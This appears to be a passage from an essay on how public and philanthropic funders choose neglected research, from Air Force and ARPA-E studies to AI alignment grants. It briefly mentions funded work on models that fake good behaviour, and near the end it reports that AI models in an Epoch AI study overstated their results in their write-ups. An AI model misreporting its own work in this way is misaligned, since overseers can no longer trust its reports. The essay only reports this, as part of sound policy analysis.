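Other researchers may also have avoided an approach because they thought it would work and feared the consequences. If so, neglected approaches will include more than their share of dangerous ones, and a funder who treats neglect as a reason to fund an approach will keep coming across them. A juror who can talk to people who turned an idea down should ask whether they expected it to fail or feared what would happen if it succeeded.

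## How well public agencies have chosen research

Public funders know less than their applicants, choose among projects that firms have passed over, face political pressure and are slow to stop funding failing projects. Only records of their decisions can show how much harm this does. An agency can choose a technology and invite firms to build it, or it can ask for ideas and pick the best, and the US Air Force has run both kinds of competition side by side. The US energy agency ARPA-E has let individual officials overrule its expert reviewers.

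### Two competitions in the Air Force

The Air Force gives grants to small firms through the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. Traditionally it told applicants what it wanted, often in great detail. In one case it asked for a durable, conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added an open competition, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. The Air Force continued to run the traditional competitions as well.

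In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) measured how winning each competition affected firms. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares narrow winners with narrow losers. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading, because the winners were probably better firms to begin with.

Three officials score each proposal separately on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds the highest-scoring proposals until the money runs out. Suppose the money covers 40 proposals. The firms ranked 40th and 41st are about equally good, and one slightly kinder official could have reversed their order, so which firm gets the grant is close to chance. If narrow winners later do much better than narrow losers, the grant is probably the reason.

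Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers fails if an official can raise a favoured applicant's score above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of firms just above the cutoff, and narrow winners and losers looked alike before the awards. The scores were also hard to manipulate. About 81% of applicants either lost despite beating some winner on part of the score or won despite trailing some loser on part of it.

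The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won a grant from the programme. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023. Leaving out the adjustments for a firm's score, rank and competition, they estimated

Y = a + b × Award + c × Award × Open.

Y is 1 if the firm later achieved some outcome, such as a military contract, and 0 if it didn't. Award is 1 for winners, and Open is 1 in the open competitions. Winning a specified award therefore changes the chance of the outcome by b, and winning an open award changes it by b + c. For military contracts, b was −8.6 percentage points and c was 20 points, so an open award raised the chance by 11.4 points.

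| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 points | −8.6 points, which could be chance |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | None detectable |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | Negative, but the evidence is weak |
| Patent that draws on an unusually wide range of fields | +7 points | None detectable |
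| More grants from the same programme | None detectable | Positive and large, but the evidence is weak |

The estimated 11.4-point increase in a firm's chance of later winning a military contract is large, since only about one in six firms in the sample won one, but the estimate is imprecise. The open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work compared with $150,000 for nine. Dividing $50,000 by 11.4% gives about $440,000 in open awards for each additional firm with a military contract. The full cost is higher because winners could then win a second grant, which averaged about $830,000.

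Military contracts are the fairest test of the specified awards. A new coating for military aircraft may never interest a venture capitalist, but if it works, the Air Force should want to buy it. The Air Force can use technology from these grants only by signing a further contract, and winning a specified award didn't make a firm more likely to get one. However, the study tracks firms rather than technologies, so some of the contracts may have been for unrelated work.

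### Different firms or different questions

The open competition attracted firms that were younger on average and more often based in places like Silicon Valley. Of its applicants, 9.7% already had venture capital, compared with 2.3% of applicants to the specified competitions. If grants help start-ups more than other firms, the open awards might have done better for that reason alone.

Howell and colleagues found that this explains only part of the difference. Adjusting for firms' age, size and technology hardly changed the results. Among 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before trying the open one, winning an open award raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital disappeared after adjustments, so the open competition's success with investors may be due more to the kind of firm it attracted. On the most cautious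 assumptions, unmeasured differences between firms could account for about half of the open awards' advantage in contracts and venture funding.

Howell and colleagues also compared broad and narrow specified topics, using data back to 2003 and measuring breadth by how much the proposals on each topic varied. Winning raised patenting on broad topics but seems to have reduced it on narrow ones.

The open competition might also have hurt the specified ones by attracting their best applicants. But specified awards had brought no benefits between 2003 and 2016 either, except more grants from the same programme. An earlier study found that Department of Energy grants under the same federal programme did help firms. The department's topics tend to cover a whole area, such as geothermal energy, rather than a single device, and more of its winners are new to the programme. Officials may therefore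 choose areas reasonably well but products badly.

### What the officials got right

Air Force officials picked the winners in both competitions, using the same criteria, and some of them judged both. The competitions differed mainly in who named the technology. Awards did badly when officials named it and well when applicants proposed it, so the results of the specified awards don't show that officials can't choose research. A firm's superior knowledge makes its forecasts hard for a funder to check, but it is useful when the firm can suggest something the funder hadn't thought of.

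The study doesn't show that the officials were good at choosing research, though. Regression discontinuity measures how much a grant helps a firm, not whether the best firms got the grants. Firms' later success depended little on their rank among the winners or among the losers, which suggests that the officials' scores were poor predictors of which firms would do well. A lottery among the sound proposals might have worked almost as well.

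The results are also weak evidence about approaches that firms neglect. The Air Force encouraged applicants to the open competition to adapt technologies they were already developing for private customers, so companies had already judged many of these technologies worth pursuing. They had neglected the military use, partly because the Air Force didn't know the technologies existed and so had never asked for them. A $50,000 grant could make a difference because a firm used it to find an interested customer inside the Air Force, and could then tell investors about that customer.

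The weapons company Anduril won its first US government contract in 2019, through an open award. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts, and in 2024 it beat Boeing and Lockheed Martin to become one of two companies building a new drone aircraft. This is a striking success for the open competition, but Anduril was a start-up backed by venture capital, so the Air Force hadn't discovered something that investors had missed.

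SPRIND's competition is closer to the open kind, since it asks for a tenfold gain and lets applicants choose the method. The Air Force results support that format, but they don't help a juror choose between two strange proposals. They also measure success by contracts, investment and patents, and a training method that anyone can freely copy may produce none of these even if it works well.

### A law that favours neglected research

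Congress created ARPA-E in 2007 to do for energy what DARPA, the defence research agency, does for the military. The U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy* (2017) requires ARPA-E to speed up major technological progress that companies probably wouldn't attempt alone "because of technical and financial uncertainty". In 2011 Congress also required the agency to report each year on any projects in areas where industry was already active, and to explain why it had funded them.

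A further amendment, from December 2020, forbids ARPA-E from funding a project unless the applicant has made a real attempt to find private money or indicates that the project isn't commercially viable on its own.

Congress thus treats neglect as a reason to fund research, and officials have to justify funding an area that isn't neglected. Neglect alone isn't enough, because officials must also consider a project's novelty, its technical merit and the team's abilities. But an investor's rejection letter helps make a proposal eligible, though a supporter of efficient neglect would count it against the proposal.

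Whether this is sensible depends on why investors said no. Physics Today's *ARPA-E doesn’t duplicate private-sector development, says GAO* (2012) reports that some House Republicans had argued that private investors would often have funded the work ARPA-E was paying for. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), investigated, and its *Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Could Benefit from Information on Applicants' Prior Funding* (2012) concluded that private investors alone would probably not have funded most of the projects. Of the first 121 projects, 91 relied on ideas that nobody had yet demonstrated in a laboratory. Venture capital firms told GAO that they generally avoid such projects and prefer products they can bring to market in less than three years. They also disliked the thin profit margins in energy.

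GAO interviewed 22 applicants who had met ARPA-E's criteria but narrowly missed out on funding, and found that only two had later secured venture capital for similar work. But only five of the others went to private investors, and thirteen applied to government or non-profit funders instead, which weakens the finding as evidence of neglect.

Starting with its third round of funding, ARPA-E asked applicants why private investors, or their own company, wouldn't pay for the work. But it gave them no guidance on how to answer, and most of the answers GAO read had little detail. One said only that the research was too risky for the company's investors, which could mean that they expected it to fail or that they didn't want to wait. Another applicant enclosed a letter from its investors saying which parts of the research they would and wouldn't fund. GAO recommended that ARPA-E consider requiring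 such letters. They are better evidence than the applicant's own account, because an applicant has an incentive to blame investors' impatience rather than the idea.

ARPA-E's staff also look for neglected areas before they invite proposals. They call these areas "white space", which includes ideas that hardly anyone has explored and gaps left by other funders, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). One official found that very little money was going to lithium-air and lithium-sulphur batteries, which might last much longer than existing lithium-ion ones.

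### Officials who overruled the reviewers

ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers as programme directors, usually for three years. Each designs a programme around a technical goal, such as a cheaper battery for electric cars, and recommends which proposals to fund. Outside experts score the proposals, but the directors don't have to follow the scores. In studies of peer review, reviewers have tended to mark down novel proposals, so this freedom might let directors recommend good ideas that a panel would reject.

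Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined how directors used their discretion. They studied the scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had chosen those with the highest scores. In a battery programme that funded nine of 74 proposals, for example, these would be the top nine.

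They then looked at 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million in total. About half would not have been funded on their scores alone. The share was 55% if the agency had ranked proposals by their average score, 52% by their lowest and 47% by their highest. It would have been about 69% if the directors had ignored the scores, so the directors agreed with the reviewers to some extent.

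The directors also favored proposals that divided the reviewers. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal scores of 4, 3 and 2, and another proposal three 3s. The averages are the same, but Goldstein and Kearney estimate that the directors were about 14 percentage points more likely to fund the first. They seem to have wanted at least one enthusiastic reviewer, even if another gave a low score. Among proposals with the same average score, they were also more likely to fund one that a reviewer had called "creative".

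Some of these choices may have had little to do with each proposal's own merits. Directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted a mixture of technologies in each programme, to raise the chance that at least one would work. A reviewer who sees only a few of the proposals can't judge how well each one fits the mixture.

### Why the results don't settle whether directors had taste

Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or some progress towards the market, such as private investment or a new company. Projects with low average scores did about as well as the others on all three measures. Across fifteen comparisons using different scores and outcomes, they found only two signs of a difference. Projects that had received an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application,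 and somewhat less likely to produce any of the three results.

The study covered only 165 projects, though, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Low-scoring projects were 3 percentage points more likely to make progress towards the market, but the margin of error runs from about 14 points less likely to 20 points more likely.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have turned out. Equal results are what we would expect if the directors were good at spotting promising proposals that reviewers had underrated. But we would also expect them if neither the directors nor the reviewers could tell good proposals from bad. This table shows made-up success rates for the two cases:

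| | Funded despite low scores | Funded with high scores | Rejected with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors spot good proposals that reviewers underrate | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Nobody can tell good proposals from bad | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Goldstein and Kearney could observe only the funded projects, which look the same in both cases.

Counts of papers and patents are also a poor measure of what ARPA-E is trying to achieve. Suppose fifteen of one director's twenty projects lead to patents that nobody uses. Another director's twenty projects produce only five patents, but one is for a battery that halves the cost of electric cars. The first director scores higher on short-term measures, although the second has done far more good. The earliest projects in the study began only six years before it ended, which is too little time to see a new energy technology spread.

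ARPA-E's supporters point to the private money its projects have attracted, which the university association AAU (2026) puts at nearly $15.2 billion, compared with $4.21 billion from the agency itself. Some of these projects might have raised the money anyway. The Air Force study dealt with this problem by comparing firms on either side of a cutoff. ARPA-E has no cutoff because its directors are free to ignore the scores, which makes it harder to measure how well they choose.

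ARPA-E could learn more about how well its directors choose projects by funding a random sample of the proposals they rejected and tracking them for as long as the ones they chose. At the average award of about $2.4 million, a hundred such projects would cost about $240 million. The comparison might show whether directors can pick projects that lead to papers, patents and investment. But if only one project in several hundred transforms an industry, a hundred would be too few to show whether directors can recognise such projects in advance.

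## How funders choose AI and alignment research

The Air Force got better results when firms proposed the technology than when officials did. Funders of AI research also have to decide how much to leave to applicants, and four of them have chosen differently. SPRIND lets applicants propose almost any new kind of AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes a list of research questions but also accepts ideas that aren't on the list. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the copy of ARPA that Kealey opposed, picked one approach to AI safety and looked for teams to carry it out. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invites some proposals but finds most of its grant opportunities itself.

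### Germany's search for new kinds of AI

SPRIND (2026) has €125 million to spend on its competition over 24 months. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), a presentation for applicants, rules out incremental improvements, copies of established models, and proposals that rely mainly on making an existing kind of model bigger.

SPRIND's ten jurors judge each proposal on its approach, work plan, team and economic viability. Economic viability includes the chance of attracting further funding, and SPRIND plans to help each of three winners raise €1 billion from public and private investors. A training method that everyone could copy for free would do poorly on this criterion, however much it benefited society. SPRIND is therefore looking mostly for research that firms would want to profit from. Firms' neglect of an idea is the strongest evidence against it in this kind of research.

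Private investors are also looking for such research. SPRIND's announcement of the ten teams mentions three European AI companies that had recently raised between $650 million and $1.1 billion each, several times SPRIND's whole budget. One was AMI Labs, which LeCun founded. SPRIND's money probably makes the most difference to teams without a famous founder.

The competition funds teams in stages, which limits how much SPRIND can lose on a bad approach. If it pays every team the maximum, SPRIND will spend €30 million before the first review in February 2027, €48 million between the first and second reviews, and the last €46.5 million on three finalists. At each review the jury can tell a team to continue, change direction or stop. To pass the first, a team needs early evidence for its idea, such as a technical report, after only seven months of work. A sound approach whose benefits appear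 only in very large models could fail this review.

The jurors also give the teams strategic and technical guidance, according to SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* (2026). This may help the teams, but a juror who has advised a project for months may find it harder to end it. The teams started in July 2026, so it is too early to say how well the jury chose.

### Britain's open call for alignment ideas

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project fund in July 2025 with £15 million. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published by AISI, reports that the total later rose to £27 million and that the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about one in thirteen of those received, with an average grant of roughly £450,000.

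UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked applicants to describe the problem and their solution in up to 500 words. AISI planned to judge these outlines on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. If three people each spent 15 minutes on every outline, 800 outlines would take 600 hours, or a full week's work for fifteen people. An idea that is hard to explain briefly could easily be rejected at this stage.

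Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from a research sponsor assigned by AISI. A separate panel assessed the final versions, so nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write.

AI companies pay for part of the fund. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business backed it from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains its $7.5 million grant partly as a way to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading labs. The fund's rules let each backer score applications by its own criteria, so a company could mark down an approach it had already decided to neglect. That would be a problem if the company had never tried the approach, but if it had tried and failed, its low score would give AISI information that public agencies rarely get.

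Some of the grants went to approaches that companies have little reason to pursue. One recipient is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is designing a system that should be safe from the start. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to act on goals of its own. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would keep neglecting safety by design.

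AISI also funded economists who study incentives. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and their colleagues want to find out, among other things, how an AI system's behaviour changes when its designers control what it remembers. Perhaps nobody at an AI company has considered this question as an economist would, in which case the companies' neglect isn't evidence against studying it.

AISI had planned another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. By then, some of the people behind the first round had left. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* lists Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two members of the team that ran the fund among the founders of a new alignment research organisation. A funder that relies on a few experts to judge research can lose much of that judgement when they leave.

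### A British agency that changed its bet

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme based on an approach that its first director, David Dalrymple, had spent years developing. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work in settings like electricity grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would persuade others to release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check for such guarantees.

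The plan included paying a team to develop specialised AI for the task, but ARIA cancelled this part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

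ARIA stopped before it had spent the money, unlike the American government at Clinch River. But applicants who had nearly finished their proposals lost the time they had put into them.

Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million it had saved into another part of the same programme. That part develops software tools that let AI agents prove that a computer program or a machine's control system behaves as it should. The tools use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to describe very different systems in one language. Because the tools will be free for anyone to use, companies have little reason to develop them, so the companies' neglect is only weak evidence against the idea.

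ARIA also no longer expects international agreement on gatekeepers any time soon. It dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as power grids, turned to cybersecurity, and replaced Dalrymple with Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the beginning. These changes may all be sensible, but they make the original choice hard to judge, because the programme could achieve something useful under its new goals without showing that its 2024 approach was good.

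The cybersecurity work should be easier to assess. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a security product. AI will verify each product, and another team will then try to break into it. A successful attack would be clear evidence of a flaw. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

### The largest philanthropic funder

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

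Coefficient Giving counts neglect in a proposal's favour. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a fellowship with Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, and the fellows' possible tasks include assessing how important, neglected and tractable a project is. People who use this method often multiply the three scores, which can count the same fact twice. If firms neglect an approach because it probably won't work, a high score for neglect should come with a lower one for tractability.

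Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), its largest open call for technical research so far, offered about $40 million and listed 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites, mostly experiments on existing language models, such as attempts to make them misbehave or to find out when they fake good behaviour. It set a high standard for proposals in three areas: more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks from AI, and new "moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people. The call made it harder for unusual ideas to win funding, unlike SPRIND's exclusions, which favour them.

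A high bar for moonshots can make sense, depending on how much a success is worth. We can compare the earlier funder with a stricter one, using the earlier pool of 875 neglected proposals, of which 20 are promising. Each grant costs one unit.

| | Earlier funder | Stricter funder |
|---|---|---|
| Approves promising proposals | 60% | 20% |
| Approves unpromising proposals | 30% | 5% |
| Grants that succeed | 12 of about 269 | 4 of about 47 |
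| Net gain if a success is worth 15 times its cost | −89 | +13 |
| Net gain if a success is worth 50 times its cost | +332 | +153 |

The stricter funder wastes far less money but misses 16 of the 20 promising ideas. If a success is worth more than about 28 times its cost, the less strict funder does more good in total, provided it can afford every grant. If money is short, the stricter funder gets more from each euro. Coefficient Giving now has much more money than it had in early 2025, which is a reason for it to be less strict.

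Its recent grants suggest that it has done so, at least for people it trusts. It gave Irving's new organisation, Resolution, $160 million to pursue rigorous alignment research, its largest AI safety grant. It also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first talking to him. Both grants depend heavily on the reputations of the people leading the work.

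Coefficient Giving also closes programmes. In February 2026, its *Request for Proposals* for AI that helps people forecast and reason carried a notice that the fund behind it was winding down and would support fewer projects than planned.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Ten years earlier, when it was called Open Philanthropy, the same organisation had to judge agent foundations, an alignment programme that almost nobody in industry or universities was pursuing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was still working on it then. Open Philanthropy found the work unusually hard to evaluate, so it asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to review MIRI's papers.

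After the reviews, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work it might support. Some advisers disagreed and thought a version of the programme could be valuable. In 2016 Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It wrote that it was very unsure of its own judgement and that MIRI had done good work in drawing attention to the problem.

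A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a leading machine learning researcher's enthusiastic review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable. Like the ARPA-E directors, it gave extra weight to one enthusiastic reviewer when others were doubtful.

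Its second reason was that by 2017 it was funding more alignment researchers elsewhere, so a large grant to MIRI was less likely to look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over all others. This reason was unrelated to the quality of the research. A funder that dominates a field may have to consider how others will interpret its grants, which can delay support for an unusual idea.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $7.7 million over two years. Late that year MIRI announced that a newer line of research, which it had started in 2017 and mostly kept private, had largely failed. MIRI has since put most of its effort into warning the public and policymakers about AI.

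The outcome fits the reviewers' doubts but doesn't settle whether they were right. They had reviewed a different line of research from the one MIRI declared a failure, and logical induction is still admired as theory, although the method is far too slow to use. Open Philanthropy also didn't expect most such grants to succeed. Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, argued in *Hits-based Giving* (2016) that a philanthropist can do well even if more than nine in ten projects fail, as long as the rest succeed on a large enough scale. By that standard, one disappointing result can't show whether a funder is doing well.

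### The complaint that funders lack taste

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field works on problems where progress is easy instead of the ones that matter most. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He proposed, in part, recruiting people with much stronger technical backgrounds. If he is right, funders who rely on the field's own experts will mostly hear that the popular problems are the important ones.

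Open Philanthropy's 2025 call gives this complaint some support. The funder acknowledged that the call's 21 areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew and were not a list of the most important ones. This is reasonable if evaluators judge familiar work better. But then even good approaches can get less money partly because few people at the funder understand them.

Funders also have few people to judge proposals. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives rough figures for the largest AI safety funders, many of them guesses from public information:

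| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

At these rates, each member of Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff would be responsible for about $14 million in 2026, and each of the OpenAI Foundation's two staff members for $125 million. Not all of them will be technical experts.

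Coefficient Giving agrees that staff time is the main limit on its work, and says it is hiring aggressively. Some of its grantmakers do have research experience. Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants there, was previously a research scientist at the safety organisation Apollo Research, according to MATS. The Norwegian study of peer review suggests that grant decisions made by two people will be noisier than a large panel's, but two people can back an idea that a panel would reject as too strange.

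Most of the money also comes from a few donors. Coefficient Giving accounted for almost three-quarters of the funding the bulletin counts in 2025 and should account for a little over half in 2026. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The smaller funders aren't all independent either. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is helping to start a newer fund, to which Moskovitz is contributing. A researcher's five rejections may therefore amount to only two or three independent ones.

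The experts who advise these funders also often know one another. Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined UK AISI, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project. He now leads an organisation that Coefficient Giving supports. UK AISI lists Buck Shlegeris, who heads the non-profit Redwood Research, as an adviser to the Alignment Project, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, and his non-profit LawZero received one of its grants.

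None of this is evidence of favouritism. The Alignment Project's advisers guide its research focus, while reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals. A small field has few experts without such connections, so a funder that excluded everyone with ties would lose much of its ability to judge technical work. But connected experts can share mistaken assumptions. The Alignment Project partly avoids this by also taking advice from a cognitive scientist and theoretical computer scientists. A juror who wants a second opinion on a strange proposal should ask someone who learned the subject elsewhere, even if that person knows less about current AI.

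### Whether AI can supply the judgement

A funder with little research taste might try to get it from an AI model. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments the model chose. The model's 2.3-fold lead over the experts looks encouraging, and models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

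Once someone has chosen a task, researchers can get feedback on it quickly. If an experiment takes two hours, a researcher can run more than 80 in a week and see after each one whether the score went up. Early mistakes do little harm, because the next experiment can correct them. But a funder that puts €20 million into each of five approaches may wait five years for five results and have no common score for comparing them. It also never learns what the rejected approaches would have achieved.

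A model that is good at the first kind of choice could be poor at the second. It learns mostly from published research, which contains few results on approaches that everyone has neglected, so its judgements have been tested least on the proposals that jurors find hardest to judge.

Epoch AI, a research group that Coefficient Giving helps to fund, gave models a task closer to finding a new approach. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

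The result comes from a single method, and it may soon be out of date because models are improving quickly. The method also tests the ability to come up with ideas, while a funder needs only to recognise a good idea when an applicant brings one. That is often easier, just as following the solution to a puzzle is often easier than finding it.

Models may be more useful to funders for running experiments than for judging proposals. Suppose a juror has €1 million for small trials of ten proposed training methods. If a model can run equally informative trials with less than half the computing power, the same budget could pay for trials of about twenty methods. The applicants would supply the methods, so the model wouldn't have to invent them. The funder should still check the measurements itself, because the models in Epoch AI's study overstated their results in their write-ups.

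Trials of this kind won't help funders judge an approach that works only at a very large scale, or conceptual research whose results can't be scored. For those, a funder could use a model's assessment as one more review. If every funder used the same model, though, they would all repeat its mistakes, and a researcher whose idea it underrated would have no other funder to turn to.
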